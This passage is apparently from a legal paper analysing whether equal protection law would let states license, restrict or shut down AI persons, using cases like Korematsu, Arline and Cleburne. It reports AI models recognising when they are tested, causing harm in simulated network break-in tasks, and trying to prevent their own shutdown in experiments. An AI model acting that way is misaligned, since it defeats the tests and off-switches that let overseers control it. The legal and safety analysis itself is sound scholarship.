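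The government's claim that it lacked time to tell loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans was misleading. In the 1980s a researcher found the original version of the army's report, in which General John DeWitt wrote that time was not the problem. He thought it impossible to tell the two groups apart however long the army took. The War Department had this passage changed, and government lawyers told the Supreme Court that there had not been enough time. The lawyers also left out naval intelligence's estimate that fewer than 3% of Japanese Americans might act as agents or saboteurs, and its recommendation to deal with people individually. EBSCO's *Korematsu v. United States* notes that the concealed evidence led to the reversal of Fred Korematsu's conviction.

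In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided". The same majority upheld limits on entry by citizens of several countries. It reviewed the policy leniently because it concerned foreigners seeking admission, and counted the policy's exceptions and case-by-case waivers in the government's favour. The Court therefore firmly rejected removing people by race, but gave little guidance on how many harmless people other kinds of security law may cover.

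A state could make the *Korematsu* argument about AI persons in good faith: some are dangerous, nobody knows which, and there is no time to find out. The obvious answer is that developers can test a model before and after release. The state could reply that models often recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test proves little. This argument is stronger than DeWitt's because researchers have measured the problem. But it has the same form, and a judge who knew this history would want to see the underlying data, including any that the state and the developers had not volunteered.

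### Race as a stand-in for gang membership

More recently, California prison officials put male prisoners in two-man cells for up to 60 days after they arrived at a new prison, and almost never paired men of different races. The officials feared violence between gangs that recruited by race, and these gangs had killed people.

In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court held that California's policy of temporarily segregating new and transferred prisoners by race had to pass strict scrutiny, because officials were using race "as a proxy for gang membership and violence". The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the policy passed, but the majority was plainly sceptical, noting that nearly all other prison systems managed without one. Justice Stevens would have struck it down at once. He pointed out that prisoners transferring from another prison already had files describing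 their past behaviour, so officials didn't need to guess from their race. California later agreed in a settlement to end the practice.

Developers' test results would serve the same purpose as those files. If a state had results showing that one model attacked other systems and another did not, it would struggle to explain why it had ignored those results and relied instead on the fact that both were AI.

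### What the 2026 sports decision allows

The U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 decision on school sports is much more favorable to rules based on group averages. The Court did not require states to make individual exceptions and, quoting an older case, said that perfection in drawing classifications "is neither possible nor necessary".

The sports case is fairly easy to reconcile with *Craig*. Nobody in the sports case disputed that males generally have physical advantages in sport, whereas in *Craig* being male predicted very little about whether someone would drive drunk. A rule may be wrong about some of the people it covers, but not about nearly all of them. The justices gave no figure for the limit. Both sides in the sports case also accepted separate teams for each sex, and no comparable agreement would exist about AI persons.

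In her partial dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Court had often protected small groups whom a generalisation did not fit. In *Caban v. Mohammed* (1979), New York let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, veto an adoption because mothers were usually closer to their children. The Court ruled for a father who was as close to his children as their mother was. Sotomayor also quoted the scholar M. Case, who found that nearly every sex classification struck down in the last quarter of the twentieth century was "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". The majority replied that the Court in *Caban* had used one father to illustrate an overbroad law and had not created an exemption for him.

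The dissenters would protect "readily identifiable, discrete subclasses", and a model may be the best example because anyone with access to a system can check exactly which weights it runs. Under the dissent's approach, a state would need a good reason to refuse an exception for a model that had passed its tests.

Under the majority's approach, the AI person would have to show that the harmless models make up an "especially large subclass". Whether they do depends on whether the court counts models or persons. Suppose a state has a million AI persons running ten models, and only one model is dangerous. If 900,000 of them run the dangerous model, a rule for all AI persons burdens 100,000 harmless ones. If only 1,000 run it, the rule burdens 999,000, which is a worse fit than Oklahoma's beer law. The Equal Protection Clause protects persons, so a court would probably count persons. The law's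 fit could then change within months as customers moved to a new model.

One of the majority's practical concerns was that judges would have to compare athletes one by one on height, muscle mass, lung capacity and much else. That concern would matter little here, because in this example the state would have to test only ten models.

### Assessing one person at a time

When some members of a group may be dangerous, disability law usually assesses each person individually. Gene Arline taught at an elementary school in Nassau County, Florida. The school board dismissed her in 1979, after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years, because it feared she would infect her pupils.

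In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a federal disability statute required an individual inquiry into whether she was fit to teach. The inquiry has four factors, which would transfer to an AI person without much difficulty:

| Factor | The teacher | An AI person running a hospital's network |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the risk | How tuberculosis spreads | Which harmful actions it takes, and what access they require |
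| Duration | How long she stays infectious | How long until someone retrains it or removes the access |
| Severity | How ill a pupil could become | Whether patients could die if the network failed |
| Probability | How likely she is to infect anyone | How often it acts harmfully in realistic tests |

Courts should normally defer to the reasonable medical judgments of public health officials on these factors and then ask whether the employer could make a reasonable adjustment. The trial court later found that Arline had been fit to teach. Congress wrote a similar standard into the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which lets employers exclude a person who poses a "direct threat" to others.

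*Arline* interprets a statute, not the Constitution, so courts would not have to apply its four factors to AI persons. But under strict scrutiny, an AI person would propose individual assessment as a less burdensome alternative. It would argue that if a school must find out whether a particular teacher is infectious, a state can find out whether a particular AI person is dangerous.

The state would answer that there are too many AI persons to examine. Age discrimination law has a rule for this kind of argument. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), an airline made its flight engineers retire at 60 for safety reasons. The Supreme Court ruled against the airline, holding that an employer may use such an age limit only if it has good grounds to believe that nearly everyone over the limit would be unsafe, or that assessing people individually is "impossible or highly impractical".

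*Criswell* also concerns a statute, but its two conditions show where a class rule for AI persons would be easiest to defend. A developer can start thousands of copies of a model in minutes, so examining each one separately might well be impractical. Testing the model once is much easier, and the result reveals a lot about every copy.

### What copies have in common

Young men share a sex and an age but otherwise differ enormously, whereas copies of one model share all their weights and therefore everything the model learned. Even identical twins are less alike than these copies, because twins share genes but learn different things.

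To see why this matters, go back to the 2%. Among 1,000 young men in Oklahoma, police had arrested about 20, and the law also restricted the other 980. Now suppose that a model does something harmful in 2% of its tasks, at random, and that 1,000 copies each do 100 tasks. The chance that any one copy gets through all its tasks without causing harm is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

So about 870 of the copies would cause harm at least once, and the other 130 would avoid it only by chance. Every copy carries the same risk, so the law would not be punishing a harmless majority for the conduct of a few.

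Researchers can also measure that risk far more precisely than they could for any human, because they can put a model through tens of thousands of simulated emergencies and could not do the same with a human administrator. If a model completes *n* independent test runs without causing harm, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate of harm in those conditions is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 clean runs and about 0.01% after 30,000. Anthropic's figure of 82% for Claude Mythos 5 in its simulated break-in task comes from only 150 runs, but it is still precise to within about six percentage points.

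Because copies of a model share the same weights, they are also likely to fail together. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of fooling any given human who runs a chemical plant. If 1,000 different people run 1,000 plants, it will fool about ten of them. If copies of one model run all the plants, and the message has a 1% chance of working on that model, there is a 99% chance that it fools none of them and a 1% chance that it fools all 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but fooling all 1,000 at once could be a national disaster. This gives the state a reason for a group rule that it could not give about humans. The least burdensome rule might be a limit on how many plants one model can run.

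An AI person would object that it has attacked nobody and is no more responsible for another copy's crime than a human is for a brother's. This objection is serious, but the state has a good answer. The AI person is more like someone carrying an infection than someone with a criminal brother, because the rule would rest on the weights it runs itself, and those weights would probably lead it to do the same thing in the same situation.

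Courts would have to decide whether each running copy of a model is a separate person or all the copies together are one. If they are one person, testing the model is already an individual assessment, and the objection that the state is generalising about a group would not arise.

### Where the resemblance ends

Copies of a model start out alike but can behave differently depending on their tools, their instructions and the memories they accumulate. One may have internet access and a vague instruction to find a hidden file, while another answers billing questions and can't send messages outside the company. Claude Mythos 5.1 often did harm in Anthropic's break-in task but behaved much better in simulated software work, so a test result is evidence about a model in a certain kind of setting. A state that tested for break-ins would have weak grounds for barring every copy from bookkeeping.

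Developers and customers also retrain models, which changes the weights. A retrained copy may have lost the flaw or acquired a new one. The original results would be a reasonable starting point but would become less informative with each round of training.

Because models can recognise when they are being tested, a passed safety test deserves less trust than a failed one. That would justify a state in demanding more evidence before clearing a model, but not in treating every cleared model as dangerous, since no AI person could then ever prove itself safe.

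### All AI, one model or one system

How much a state could prove would depend heavily on how many AI persons it tried to generalise about.

| Rule covers | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All AI persons | Weak for most dangers | Models from a single developer ranged from 12% to 82% in the break-in task |
| All models from one developer | Somewhat better | Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 33%, against 82% for Claude Mythos 5 |
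| All copies of one model, in a stated setting | Strongest | Says less about other settings and retrained copies |
| One AI person | Most specific, but often thin | Its own record may cover only a few dozen jobs |

The best evidence about an individual AI person would often be evidence about its copies, which is almost never true of humans. The last row may therefore seem surprising, since courts usually prefer evidence about the individual. If an AI person has done 40 jobs without causing harm, we can conclude only that it probably causes harm in fewer than about 7% of jobs. Thousands of tests on its model would be more informative, provided they reproduced its instructions, tools and memories reasonably well.

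A rule for all AI persons that relied on evidence about a few models would very likely fail strict scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, it might survive if the state had tested every widely used model and found the danger in the models that most AI persons run. The sports decision would help the state in that case, but *Craig* would be a serious obstacle if the danger were rare.

Some features belong to the whole class. As long as AI persons consist of software, people can copy any of them, and some can copy themselves. A state that relied on copyability would not be generalising from a few members. But being copyable harms nobody on its own, so the state would still need evidence that copying makes a particular danger worse. It could more easily justify a rule about making copies than one that kept all AI persons out of certain jobs.

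If the rule covered only one model, lawmakers would be wise not to name it in the statute. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named people or groups without a trial, and an AI person might argue that a statute restricting "all copies of Claude Mythos 5" is one. The state could reply that the restriction prevents harm and punishes nobody. A safer approach would be to write the test and the failing score into the law and let an agency apply them to each model. The law could cover copies and retrained descendants of a failed model by default, but give them a quick and affordable way to show that their weights or circumstances had changed enough to remove the danger.

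## Would a licensing requirement be narrowly tailored?

Based on past cases about race and sex, a law that required every AI person to hold a licence would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny and probably fail intermediate scrutiny. A law that required a licence only for systems and organisations that tests had shown to have a dangerous ability would have a much better chance under both.

### How a licence would work

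The United States already licenses drugs, nuclear reactors and aircraft before anyone may use them. A drug company runs trials in stages and has to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that its product is safe and effective for a stated use. A power company needs federal approval to build a reactor and to run it. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design once, after extensive testing, and then checks that each aircraft matches that design.

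The aircraft system suits AI persons best, because copies of a model have the same weights. Officials could test the model thoroughly and then check each copy only for changes in its tools, instructions or training.

An AI licence would probably work like this:

1. Something triggers the duty to apply, such as the computing power used in training, a score on a preliminary test, or simply being an AI person.
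2. Testers examine what the system can do, such as designing a virus or breaking into a network, and how it behaves when it has the chance.
3. An agency decides, usually after requiring the applicant to prove that the system is safe.
4. If the agency refuses, the system may not run. The developer can retrain it and apply again, or the agency can approve it for limited work.

The federal government already reviews some AI models before release, though the process is nominally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. According to BGR's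 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

A mandatory federal scheme would also take time to set up. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. These steps could take eight months in total, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule, so the tests in the rule could be out of date before they took effect. Congress could exempt the agency from most of these steps.

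An AI person can't run at all while it waits for approval, whereas a drug company in the same position loses sales. An AI person that was already running when the law took effect would be suspended until its application was approved, unless the law let it continue in the meantime.

### Why equal protection hardly matters today

Under present law, equal protection would be a minimal obstacle to licensing AI models. Developers are not a protected class and models are not persons, so a licensing law would get rational-basis review. Free speech and administrative law would be bigger obstacles.

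A developer could still claim that an agency had irrationally singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner bring such a claim because her village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land to connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from other owners. An agency could defeat most such claims by recording why it treated developers differently.

All this assumes that a licensing law singles out nobody in a protected class. If AI were a protected class, the government would have to prove that the same law was justified.

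### Two drafts

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two bills, both meant to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on essential networks.

- **Draft A:** No AI person may operate in the state without a licence.
- **Draft B:** No system or organisation that scores above a stated level on published tests of dangerous ability may operate in the state without a licence.

Draft A requires a licence for an AI person that does bookkeeping but not for a biotechnology company run by humans. Draft B could easily require one for the company but not for the AI bookkeeper.

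Draft A classifies by AI status on its face, so it would get heightened scrutiny. Draft B would probably get rational-basis review, but a court might decide that its tests are a proxy for being an AI, so it is worth analyzing Draft B under heightened scrutiny too.

### Draft A and the bookkeeper

Preventing pandemics is probably a compelling interest, but licensing an AI bookkeeper does little to serve it. The state would distinguish Draft A from Oklahoma's beer law in *Craig v. Boren* on the ground that a harmless AI person can get a licence, while a careful 19-year-old man had no test he could pass to buy beer. Licensing assesses individuals, which courts usually prefer to rules about groups.

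This is the state's best argument on overinclusion, and it would help. But Draft A still makes every AI person wait, pay and prove it is safe before it may do anything. Strict scrutiny can apply even if that burden is temporary. In *Johnson v. California*, the Supreme Court applied it to a policy that segregated prisoners for up to 60 days.

The closest American precedent for Draft A is an 1892 federal law that required Chinese labourers to obtain certificates of residence or face deportation. A labourer who had missed the deadline needed a white witness to show that he had lived in the country when the law passed. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Fong Yue Ting v. United States* (1893), but it relied on the federal government's power over immigration. A state licensing AI persons that already operate there would not have that power.

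Draft A also does not address most of the danger, because it does not cover capable AI systems that remain property. A developer could avoid the licensing requirement by persuading a court that its model was not a person.

### Humans who need no licence

The AI person's best evidence would be that a human can do the same risky work without a licence. The job, the access and the possible damage would be the same, so the main difference that could explain the law would be that one worker is an AI.

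The best precedent is *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). In 1980 Jan Hannah bought a house in Cleburne, Texas, to lease as a supervised home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The city required a special permit, renewable every year, and the council voted three to one to deny it. Apartment buildings, boarding houses and ordinary hospitals in the same area did not need one.

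The U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply heightened scrutiny to discrimination against people with intellectual disabilities, and accepted that they differ from other people in ways that matter to many laws. It still ruled against the city. The difference mattered only if the home would threaten the city's interests in a way the permitted buildings would not, and nothing in the record suggested that it would.

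The city of Cleburne lost under rational basis review, the most lenient test. A state that required a licence from an AI network administrator, but not from a human with the same passwords, would have to justify that difference under a much stricter test. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), a religious freedom case, the Supreme Court also compared activities by the risk they pose.

The state would answer that AI administrators pose different risks from human ones, because copies of one flawed model might run the networks of a thousand hospitals. That is a good reason to license any administrator, human or AI, whose failure could disable many hospitals, but not to license an AI person that runs one clinic's network.

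The comparison is much weaker for jobs in which humans need licences too. States license doctors and lorry drivers, and the federal government licenses reactor operators. An AI person would have little reason to object to an equivalent test for the same job, provided the test measured competence rather than resemblance to a human.

### Would anything less work as well?

In *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2013), a case about race in admissions, the Supreme Court said that a racial classification fails strict scrutiny if a race-neutral alternative would work "about as well and at tolerable administrative expense". An AI person challenging a licensing requirement would propose the measures below as alternatives. California, New York and Illinois already use some of them.

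| Alternative | Would it work as well as a licence? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | No, if the danger is immediate. Officials learn what the developer knows but cannot stop the system |
| Independent audits | Nearly, if auditors test before release and a failure blocks it, but then the audit is a licence under another name |
| Incident reporting | Yes, for harms that start small and recur. No, for a catastrophe without warning signs |
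| Compulsory insurance | Only up to the limit of the policy. Insurers would examine systems before covering them |
| Liability after harm | Yes, where money can repair the harm and the defendant can pay. Otherwise no |

Liability deserves more explanation, because it is how American law deals with most risky conduct. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

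0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

Society should be willing to spend nearly that much to remove the risk. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million.

Fear of a lawsuit gives a developer with $100 million in assets no reason to spend more than that on safety. An AI person that owned almost nothing would have even less to lose. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount victims could recover, but no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss.

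Voluntary testing is another alternative. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours technical collaboration between government and industry over a sweeping pre-approval regime. An AI person would point out that the president also chose a voluntary system, since his order states it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

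Later events weaken that argument. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) recounts that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A state could cite these events as evidence that officials did not think voluntary testing was enough. The AI person could reply that officials used existing powers to deal with particular models and did not need a licence for every AI.

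### Harm that cannot be undone

The government's best reply to all of these alternatives is that a remedy after the fact is worthless if the harm can't be undone. A court can order a developer to compensate a hospital for a week of lost data, but no order can recall a virus, and after a large enough disaster there might be nobody left to sue or to pay. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo arguing for mandatory vetting, points out that the country has long regulated products that affect health and safety before their release.

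This argument would probably rule out liability as an alternative to licensing for any system that could help release a pathogen, and would substantially weaken the case for disclosure and incident reporting. But it does not apply to an AI bookkeeper whose worst mistake is a wrong invoice. It also depends on tests that can find the danger. If an agency's tests miss most dangerous models, perhaps because the models can detect that they are being tested, licensing causes delay without preventing much harm. Sexton concedes that the catastrophic impacts are "still theoretical", although he says that the capabilities are not.

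Waiting for a licence can also do irreversible harm. If an AI person would have helped a hospital save two patients a month, six more patients would die during a three-month wait, and a court would want the agency to have taken those deaths into account.

Most importantly, irreversibility is a reason to check dangerous systems before they run, but not to check every AI person. Draft B would require that check for dangerous systems without requiring it for the bookkeeper, so it is the alternative most likely to show that Draft A is not narrowly tailored.

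The state might object that Draft B could miss a dangerous model. Suppose AI persons in the state run 200 models, ten of them dangerous. Draft A puts all 200 through the full examination. Draft B starts with a short test, which sends 25 models to the full examination, including nine of the dangerous ones. Draft A's extra 175 examinations could catch the tenth, which would matter a great deal if that model might start a pandemic. But the state could lower the passing score on the short test. If that sent 50 models to the full examination, including all ten dangerous ones, examining the other 150 would find no more dangerous models. The state would have to show, with evidence from real tests, that no affordable short test could catch every dangerous model while sparing most of the others the full examination.

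Draft A would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny because it covers too many harmless AI persons and too few dangerous systems, and because a neutral law could probably achieve the same purpose.

Draft A would have trouble even under intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least burdensome law and, under the Supreme Court's 2026 sports decision, allows a classification to be wrong about some of the people it covers. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), the Court struck down an Alabama law that made only husbands pay alimony, supposedly to help needy wives. It did so partly because Alabama judges already held a hearing on each couple's finances and could have identified needy spouses of either sex with little extra work. A state that already had the staff and tests to examine AI persons could likewise examine other dangerous systems and excuse the harmless AI persons early.

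Draft A would therefore probably fail intermediate scrutiny too, though this is less certain. Its chances would improve if most AI persons ran models with a proven dangerous ability, and if getting the licence took only days and cost little.

### Draft B under the same tests

Draft B's purpose is easier to defend because the tests show a judge which ability the state considers dangerous and at what level.

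Draft B would burden an AI system that can design a lethal virus, even though the system may never want to. An AI person might object that being able to do something doesn't show an intention to do it. But the government already applies this kind of rule to humans. Under federal law, people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must pass a security check, however peaceful their plans.

However, Draft B does not cover a human virologist working alone, even if she can do everything a licensed AI person can, because she is neither a system nor an organisation. A court might forgive this omission because few individuals could reach the danger level without a laboratory's support, but a careful legislature would add "or individual" to the wording.

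Deciding who has to take the test is harder. No state can test everyone, and if officials tested every AI person but no humans, the short test would become a small version of Draft A. The state could avoid this by testing anyone, human or AI, who takes a specified step, such as buying equipment that makes DNA or gaining control of a network that serves more than a certain number of people.

With those repairs, Draft B would probably survive strict scrutiny as applied to pathogens, where tests can measure the ability and remedies after the fact would come too late. It would be more vulnerable if the legislature added a vaguer danger such as loss of control, for which the tests are less developed and the evidence is weaker. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would very likely survive for both pathogens and network attacks, as long as the legislature had substantial evidence that its tests predict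 the danger.

### Procedures that would help

Good procedures would make a licence less burdensome and harder for officials to abuse. Draft A would fail even with them, because a fair and prompt hearing does not justify requiring a bookkeeper to have a licence. Whether Draft B survives could easily depend on its procedures.

**Published criteria.** The laundryman in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* had met the city's drainage and sanitation requirements. He applied for permission to operate on 1 June 1885, and the board refused him a month later. The ordinance set no standard he could point to, so officials could choose by nationality. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the city had given no reason for treating Chinese applicants differently and concluded that the only reason was hostility.

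The federal review system has a similar weakness. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had still not released its framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. A court applying heightened scrutiny could hardly judge how well a test fit a danger if it was not allowed to see the test. The agency could keep dangerous test questions secret, but it would have to publish what it measured and what score counted as failing.

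**Deadlines.** In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law because a censor could delay a film for too long. The Court required the state to decide within a short fixed period and then either issue the licence or go to court, where the state had to prove its case. *Freedman* is about speech, but the same rules would suit an AI person that cannot run while it waits for a licence. If an agency missed a 30-day deadline, the licence could take effect automatically, perhaps with limits on the most dangerous work.

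If an agency refused a licence, written reasons would let an AI person fix the fault or show that the agency was wrong. They would also help expose retaliation. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an AI approval agency would probably punish politically disfavoured companies, and such an agency could also punish disfavoured AI persons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators are drafting a bill that would let the government block a model's release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. If the model were a person, it would need its own right of appeal, because its developer might prefer to give up and train another model.

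The hearing may also have to come before the penalty. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured driver's licence after a child rode her bicycle into his car and he did not post security for the damages. The Supreme Court held that Georgia first had to give him a hearing on whether he was likely to be at fault. But officials can act without a prior hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let the city seize and destroy food its inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue for its value later if they were wrong. An agency could probably suspend an AI person on the same principle. It could not safely delete one before a hearing, because a deleted AI person could not challenge the decision afterwards.

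A licence that expires lets the agency retest a system after retraining and drop requirements that are no longer necessary, but the AI person then risks being stopped at every renewal. A fairer rule would let an AI person that applied on time keep running until the agency decided, unless new tests showed a serious danger. The agency should also have to justify the danger level every few years, or the law would eventually become a permanent burden based on old evidence.

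## Would a shutdown mandate survive?

Judging from cases about detaining dangerous humans, a state could probably suspend a particular AI person in an emergency under either strict or intermediate scrutiny, as long as a judge reviewed the decision quickly. The state would find it harder to defend a rule that every AI system must have an off-switch, since no human has to carry one, and it could hardly ever defend deletion. The best-known objection to AI rights, that they would stop people from switching off a dangerous system, therefore applies mostly to deletion rather than suspension.

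### The case against rights

In an interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, Bengio called demands for AI rights "a huge mistake". He also warned that rights would mean "we're not allowed to shut them down", which is a claim about law.

Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that personhood would make it "much harder" to align and contain AI, and that controlling a system that believes it has rights "may well be impossible". He is mainly predicting behaviour, as he thinks a system trained to expect rights would act as if it had them, whatever a court said. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights if he saw evidence that AI models were conscious.

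*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes two more critics. Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history". The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that corporations with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people. But a state could still close such a corporation, just as it can close a bank.

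Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make the broadest argument in *The Rights Monster*. They think that today's AI systems are probably not conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind to support personhood. They also argue that almost any rights for AI, even corporate ones, would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Their example is Delaware, which is exploring a kind of company that an AI agent could run alone. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) adds that such an AI would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. He describes the purpose of rights as "freedom from control". He also points out that AIs with the vote could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters.

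"Freedom from control" is too broad as a description of American law, since prisoners have rights and the state still controls them. But the point about copying matters even if AI persons never vote, because a million of them could each demand a hearing before officials switched them off. Brakel expects AI systems with rights to challenge even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content, and thinks some challenges might succeed. The critics therefore have a stronger argument that rights would make shutdown slow and expensive than that rights would make it illegal.

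### Stopping a system without destroying it

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, accept for argument that some future AI systems will be natural persons, and deny that this would outlaw an off-switch. Their argument has six steps:

1. Humans keep their rights to life and security, so governments must protect them from AI.
2. Only natural personhood makes the switch a legal problem, because states can already dissolve corporate persons.
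3. An AI natural person would have a right to continued existence, which would protect its memory and identity and forbid its deletion.
4. Suspension leaves all of that intact. It restricts only liberty, which governments restrict routinely.
5. Courts should therefore apply the law of quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, and leave the law of execution for deletion.
6. Governments must use the least restrictive means that works. Suspension nearly always works, so it is lawful and deletion usually is not.

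The argument depends most on the fourth step. A human in detention ages and experiences the confinement, but Alexander and Simon compare a suspended AI to someone in dreamless sleep who does not age. As evidence that companies can afford suspension, they cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But they want to protect more than the weights. An AI person that had worked in a hospital for three years could lose its memories of those years if the company kept only the weights.

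They also understate the harm of suspension when they write that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. After a year of suspension, the hospital would probably have replaced the system, and some of the patients it knew might have died. A court would probably treat the suspension as a serious loss of liberty, though a much smaller one than deletion.

Under the proposed procedure, a trusted AI that is not itself a person would watch AI persons for published signs of danger and could disable one immediately. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the system. Since a suspended AI person can't speak for itself, an agent it chose in advance would represent it and could appeal. The government might have to justify the suspension again regularly, perhaps by showing that no new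 technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. If an AI person had already caused serious harm, it would get a trial with a higher standard of proof. A court could order deletion only under the standards that govern the death penalty.

Alexander and Simon concede that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion, that acting on predicted danger may be the most controversial part of their scheme, and that a ban on deletion leaves some risk that a restarted system will do harm again. The scheme also depends on technology that may prove impossible, and on both humans and AI persons accepting it. They do not think any current system qualifies as a natural person, and they do not advocate building one that would.

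They also think rights could make shutdown easier in practice. In experiments, AI systems sometimes try to prevent their own shutdown, and a system that trusted that its suspension was temporary would have less reason to resist. *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* warns that a misaligned system may cooperate less if humans deny it any right to self-preservation.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also see a danger of violent conflict between humans and misaligned AI. According to *Beyond Control*, an essay on their work, they doubt that a right not to be turned off would help, because any security it gave AI would take control away from humans, so an AI would not expect humans to honour it. Alexander and Simon's narrower right seems more credible, because humans could still stop the system and would have to promise only to store it and review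 the case. No one knows whether a capable AI would trust that promise.

### Why not dangerous humans?

Alexander and Simon argue from due process and from rights-balancing, in which courts weigh one person's rights against another's. Much of what they cite is European or international and does not bind American courts. The bigger gap is that they do not analyse equal protection. A state satisfies due process if it treats a person fairly, but under equal protection it must also explain why it treats that person differently from others. A law that detained dangerous people only if they were Catholic would violate equal protection even if it gave each of them a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal.

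The Supreme Court has applied equal protection to detention. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), New York had kept a prisoner in a mental hospital after his sentence ended, without the jury review it offered everyone else facing civil commitment. The Court held that this violated equal protection, even though prisoners are not a protected class.

In *Heller v. Doe* (1993), by contrast, five justices upheld a Kentucky law that set a lower standard of proof for committing people with intellectual disabilities (clear and convincing evidence) than for committing mentally ill people (beyond a reasonable doubt). They applied rational-basis review and reasoned partly that intellectual disability is easier to diagnose. If AI persons were a protected class, a state could not rely on *Heller*, because rational-basis review required only that Kentucky's reasons be conceivable.

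So a state would have to explain why AI persons must have off-switches and dangerous humans need not. The state's simplest answer, that nobody can fit a human with one, explains only why humans are exempt. Suppose a company invented a harmless implant that could pause a human for an hour. Hardly any legislature would require it for everyone, or even for all 20-year-old men, although young men commit far more than their share of violence. An AI person would argue that lawmakers who would refuse this rule for humans need a better reason to impose it on AI.

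The state would have to explain why only AI should bear the burden of a shutdown mandate, even if that burden is light. It could also argue that only AI can be paused without loss, so a switch is gentler on an AI person than jail is on a human, but that would not be a reason to single out AI. Similarly, a state could not vaccinate only one ethnic group against a disease that everyone spreads, even if members of that group never got sore arms from injections.

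A real difference between groups helps the state defend a law if the difference explains why the law is needed. In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law about children born abroad to unmarried parents. The law required citizen fathers, but not citizen mothers, to formally establish their parenthood before their children could claim citizenship. Five justices upheld it, partly because giving birth already proves who the mother is.

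The state's best answer is that the police can already stop humans. A human has one body, has to sleep, and can be handcuffed. The police can't do the same to an AI person that runs on rented computers in three countries and can copy itself to a fourth while they wait for a warrant. An off-switch would make AI persons about as easy to stop as humans already are. Voters would refuse the implant because the police can stop humans without it.

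That answer fits some AI persons better than others. For example, someone could stop an AI that runs entirely inside a warehouse robot by taking out the battery. The answer also justifies only a switch that works roughly like an arrest, which officials may make for stated reasons and must defend afterwards. If the law required developers to install switches and let them use the switches at will, a developer could threaten to suspend any AI person that asked for wages. No American employer has that power over a human worker, and the state would have helped to create it.

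Alexander and Simon suggest that a natural AI person should be strongly inclined to act morally and able to keep promises. If courts used that standard, the most dangerous systems would remain property, and the state could switch them off without any equal protection problem. But AI persons would then be the best-behaved systems, and evidence about other systems would have little bearing on them. To justify shutting down AI persons, the state would also have to show that courts sometimes recognise the wrong systems as persons, or that well-behaved systems can change.

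### What the state must prove before it detains a human

Four Supreme Court cases set out most of what American law requires. They are mainly about due process, but they also show how the state treats humans, and an equal protection challenge would start by comparing that with how it treats AI persons. A state that gave AI persons the same protections would have much less unequal treatment to justify.

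*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) explains how to decide what procedure is fair. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading medical reports, without a hearing. The Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely a mistake was, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much they would burden the government. It ruled against him because he could get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, even though that usually took more than a year.

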